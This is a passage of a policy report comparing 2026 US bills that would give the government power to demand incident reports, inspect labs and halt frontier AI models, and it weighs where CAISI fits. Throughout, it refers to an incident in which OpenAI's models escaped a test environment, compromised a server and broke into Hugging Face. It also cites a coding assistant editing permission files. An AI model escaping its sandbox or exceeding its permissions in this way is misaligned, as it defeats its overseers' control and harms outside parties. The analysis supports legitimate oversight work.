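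4. CISA checks, if necessary by inspecting the site.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider but would have to obey in the meantime. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. The Secretary could issue subpoenas and take sworn testimony, so the bill contains some version of all five powers. It gives CAISI no role, though the Commerce Secretary could ask CAISI for advice.

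The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, because a covered incident has to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a structured test. Homeland Security could argue that the models left the test when they escaped its environment, since breaking into another company's servers was not part of ExploitGym. OpenAI could reply that the models were still working on the task it had set them. The text is stamped July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in, so the drafters probably did not have this case in mind.

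### The FRONTIER Act

The second bill, the FRONTIER Act, came from six House members led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) described it as a plan for security audits by independent auditors that the Commerce Department would accredit. The bill would also require companies to report incidents and let the government stop a model.

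A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, receive incident reports and license the auditors, which the bill calls independent verification organisations. The largest developers would have to let a licensed auditor see unredacted records at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). These are companies that over three years had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Developers one tier down would only need an audit of whether they followed their own safety framework, according to Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation.

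An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at an expedited hearing, and the developer could then challenge it in court. Each violation could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

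The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set a much lower threshold for reporting an incident than for issuing an emergency order. Losing control of a model would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody got hurt, whereas the state laws require death or injury. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, notes that companies would have 72 hours to report, instead of the 15 days in the sponsors' earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. An emergency order would require an imminent catastrophic risk, and the bill defines catastrophic risk much as the state laws do.

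The earlier draft would have had CAISI license the auditors. FRONTIER gives that job to the Under Secretary, and Trahan's summary does not mention CAISI. The July version would also have stopped states from imposing new duties like those in the California, New York and Illinois laws. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

By early December, Trahan had revised the bill to leave stronger state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that she was still talking to Obernolte, who had not formally backed the new version. The revised bill would still let the government block dangerous models but has no binding federal safety standards.

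### Proposals in the autumn

Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was preparing his own kill switch bill, but senators did not expect any of the pending bills to advance, according to *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

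On November 19, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs said she wanted a law under which "Americans' safety never depends on a company's promise". A discussion draft followed in early December. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are deployed, even internally. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions against third parties.

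The SAFE AI Act would also give CAISI the authority to limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and to require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halts almost as soon as the bill passed, but most of the bill's other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

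Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a separate proposal in a November essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, and government power to block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. The essay outlines legislation, so Congress would still have to decide who holds the power, what the penalties are, and how a company could appeal.

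Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to his press release as carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would create a licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the system, and independent verification organisations would do the testing.

Any of these bills that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control Congress, but President Trump can still veto what it passes.

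### The proposals against the five powers

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act (July text) | SAFE AI Act (draft) | Amodei's outline | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the powers | Homeland Security, through CISA | Commerce Secretary and a new Under Secretary | Commerce Secretary and CAISI | The government | A new regulator in Commerce |
| Notification | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Incident reports required; deadline unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
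| Records and testimony | Subpoenas and sworn testimony | Licensed auditors see unredacted records | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Inspection or access | On-site checks after an order | Through licensed auditors | Government evaluators inside companies | Evaluators inside companies | Through independent verifiers |
| Stopping a model | After a covered incident | On an imminent catastrophic risk | Emergency halts; blocking releases | Blocking risky training | Refusing approval for release |
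| Penalty | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million per violation per day | Civil penalties; amount unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Appeal | Secretary, then appeals court | Hearing, then courts | Sponsors promise "due process" | Unclear | Unclear |
| CAISI's role | None | None apparent | Sets limits on development | Unclear | Unclear |
| Status in early December | Introduced July 23 | Introduced July 23, since revised | Discussion draft | Essay | Introduced December 3 |

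### Which days in July would have changed

If the FRONTIER Act had been in force, its most important effect would have been to require OpenAI to tell the Under Secretary about the July 5 server takeover by July 8, if the takeover counted as loss of control. An auditor with a right to see the records could also have questioned the July 7 restart of the tests. But the Secretary probably could not have ordered OpenAI to keep the tests stopped, because one compromised server would hardly have shown an imminent risk of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

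The Kill Switch Act's 15-day period would have ended on July 20, the day OpenAI made the link to Hugging Face anyway. The bill could have been more useful over the next nine days, if its exclusion for testing did not apply. Homeland Security could have ordered OpenAI to stop every version of the research model and then sent inspectors to check that it had. OpenAI was already trying to shut the model down, so the inspection would probably have helped more than the threat of a fine.

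Both the SAFE AI Act and Amodei's outline would put evaluators inside the company, where they would have had the best chance of changing what happened on July 7. They might have known about the compromised server and objected to restarting the tests, though they could have misread the warning signs as OpenAI's staff did. The SAFE AI Act would also have required a test of the research model before anyone at OpenAI used it. But the act's measures would apply only after an 18-month delay, so Congress would have had to pass it by early January 2025 for them to apply on July 7. Under Amodei's outline, the government could also have blocked further training of the research model once it knew what had happened, perhaps four days before OpenAI halted the training on July 25.

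The MONITOR Act would probably have changed nothing in those weeks. Its main control applies when a developer wants to release a model, and OpenAI never planned to release the research model.

### Who should hold the powers

Congress could give CAISI enforcement powers, make it a tester by statute, or put the powers in another office.

Giving CAISI enforcement powers, as the SAFE AI Act partly does, would put decisions close to the people who understand the models. But CAISI is small, and to write binding rules and defend them in court, it would need lawyers and inspectors as well as more testers. It would also remain in the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is economic growth. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to the Energy, State or Defense Department for this reason.

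The second option has the most committee support. The House Science Committee's AI Security and Innovation Act takes this approach and would also order a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and have more authority. Another House proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can develop their successors, according to Rep. Whitesides's office. These bills would make CAISI harder to sideline or abolish, but a company could still refuse its requests.

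Making CAISI's evaluations mandatory would not help much unless CAISI grew. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that a mandatory evaluation with a deadline restrains developers only to the extent that CAISI has enough staff to keep up with new models.

Most of the proposals take the third option. FRONTIER and MONITOR would each create a new regulator in Commerce, and a bill from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board. The Kill Switch Act would use CISA instead of creating a new agency. A new regulator could hire for the job from the start, but it would have no experience testing models at first, so CAISI would have to share what it knew. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill for giving too little attention to the office that would carry it out.

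The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan has argued for leaving most of the testing to private organisations. Its *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), written for the earlier draft, describes private verifiers as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Private verifiers could also pay salaries closer to those at AI labs. But they could not access classified intelligence as easily as CAISI can, and a verifier that depends on fees from a few large developers has some incentive to please them.

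In an emergency, CAISI should probably test and advise, an investigator should have the right to obtain records, and a senior official should be able to order a stop. If the law settled these roles beforehand, one person could call on all three within hours. The June 12 letter is an example of how badly this can go without such a law. The department stopped two models while its own testers apparently had little influence.

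### Whether CAISI would lose the companies' candour

Enforcement powers could make CAISI worse at testing. Its best results have depended on companies voluntarily disclosing their weak points, as Anthropic did when it handed over prototypes and documents about known flaws. If CAISI could fine Anthropic or halt a model because of what such documents revealed, Anthropic's lawyers would want to approve them before the company shared them. Engineers might also stop mentioning problems they weren't asked about. As a result, the government might get less information despite having a stronger right to it.

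An investigator can compel companies to hand over facts without also punishing them. The NTSB can demand evidence but cannot fine an airline. It invites the airline and the aircraft's maker to send engineers to help investigate, but it keeps their lawyers out. Federal law also bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The US Chemical Safety Board can subpoena chemical companies after an accident but issues no fines, and NIST's building investigators have similar powers.

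Aviation has also protected voluntary reports by sending them to an agency other than the regulator. Since 1976, NASA has collected well over a million confidential reports from pilots about mistakes and near-misses, and it removes their names before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can penalise pilots, generally does not use these reports against them, except in cases of accidents or crimes.

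An airline deals with NTSB investigators after a crash, while CAISI works with developers all year and needs their goodwill for the next test. A developer also has more secrets to protect than a pilot reporting a missed instruction. These examples are therefore a better argument for a separate investigator than for giving CAISI's testers subpoena power. NIST could house the investigators elsewhere in the agency and borrow CAISI's staff for technical advice, with a rule on what those staff may pass back to CAISI.

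The SAFE AI Act poses the greatest risk to companies' candour with CAISI, because CAISI would set limits for the same companies that now cooperate with it voluntarily. But the government would depend less on candour if its evaluators already worked inside those companies. FRONTIER would shift the problem to private auditors. Developers would have reason to be guarded with them too, because the auditors would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary.

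### Regulatory capture

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, who advises President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Rules that require evaluators and compliance staff may favor large companies, which can afford both, and keep smaller rivals out. A company that helps write the rules can also make them fit its own practices.

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considered it much weaker than FRONTIER and thought the bill might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release. Anthropic said it would revise the draft after safety advocates objected (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The complaint in this case was that Anthropic wanted too little regulation, not that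 it wanted to burden its competitors.

The bills are meant to spare small companies. The Kill Switch Act would apply only to companies with at least $500 million in AI revenue, and FRONTIER would limit its continuous audits to a few of the largest companies. FRONTIER would also require auditors to prove they are independent of the industry, and a congressional watchdog would review them every year. These safeguards may not be enough, but companies already have considerable influence over CAISI because it can examine their models only with their permission. A legal right of access would reduce that influence.

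### Competition with China

A licensing queue or a shutdown order would slow American developers while their Chinese rivals kept working. Trump cited America's lead over China as a reason for postponing his own voluntary order in May. A delay of a few weeks could matter to a company if a competitor released a similar model first, and to the government if it wanted the model for defence.

This objection is strongest against MONITOR, which would require approval for every advanced model, including those that turned out to be harmless. It is weak against a duty to report incidents, which would take some staff time but delay nothing. Emergency orders fall in between, because a provisional FRONTIER order would affect one developer's model for at most 45 days while other American companies carried on. In July the most capable American models had a clear lead over China's Kimi K3 at simulated network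 attacks, so a short delay to one of them would probably have done the country little harm. That lead could shrink, which is a reason to keep the orders short.

### Mistaken or abusive shutdowns

An official could shut down a safe model because of a misunderstanding, or to punish a company the White House disliked. Relations between the administration and Anthropic in 2026 make the second possibility easy to imagine. A shutdown could also cause harm if hospitals or power companies relied on the model.

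Lieu replies that the government already shuts models down, but without proper rules. He calls the export letter of June 12 a "blunt trade instrument" and says it had no defined thresholds and "no graduated options". His bill would let Homeland Security slow a model or restrict part of it instead of stopping it completely. It would also require the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing its rules.

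FRONTIER protects companies better than Kill Switch does. Its orders expire, the Secretary has to justify them at a hearing, and a developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk only through these orders. That limit might have ruled out a letter like the one Anthropic received, although officials could have claimed to be acting on other grounds. Kill Switch orders have no expiry date, and the first appeal goes to the official who issued the order, which may be tolerable for three days but would be hard on a company if the order lasted three months.

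### Defining loss of control

Officials need to know what counts as loss of control before they can demand a report or order a stop. FRONTIER lists loss of control as a critical safety incident, but its definitions section does not explain the term. Companies would have to guess what it covers until the Under Secretary issued guidance, and a company that did not want to report an incident would interpret the term narrowly.

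The Kill Switch Act's definition covers a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, and one of its examples is a model that changes safety restrictions without permission. This is too broad for ordinary use, because it could cover a coding assistant that edits a permissions file to finish a routine job, which probably happens often and rarely matters. The definition also excludes structured testing, so it might not cover models that escape a test and break into another company's systems, as in the incident that made the bill famous.

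In 2022, Congress required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents counted. A law on AI incidents could face the same delay.

Congress could borrow the definition in the October guidance from CAISI, the NSA and CISA, which applies during testing and does not require harm to outsiders. A company could still dispute whether its agents' actions were "significant", as the definition requires. But the definition would suit a duty to report, because a false alarm would waste only a few hours. An order to stop a model should require stronger evidence that the danger is continuing, because a mistaken order could do far more harm to the company and its customers.
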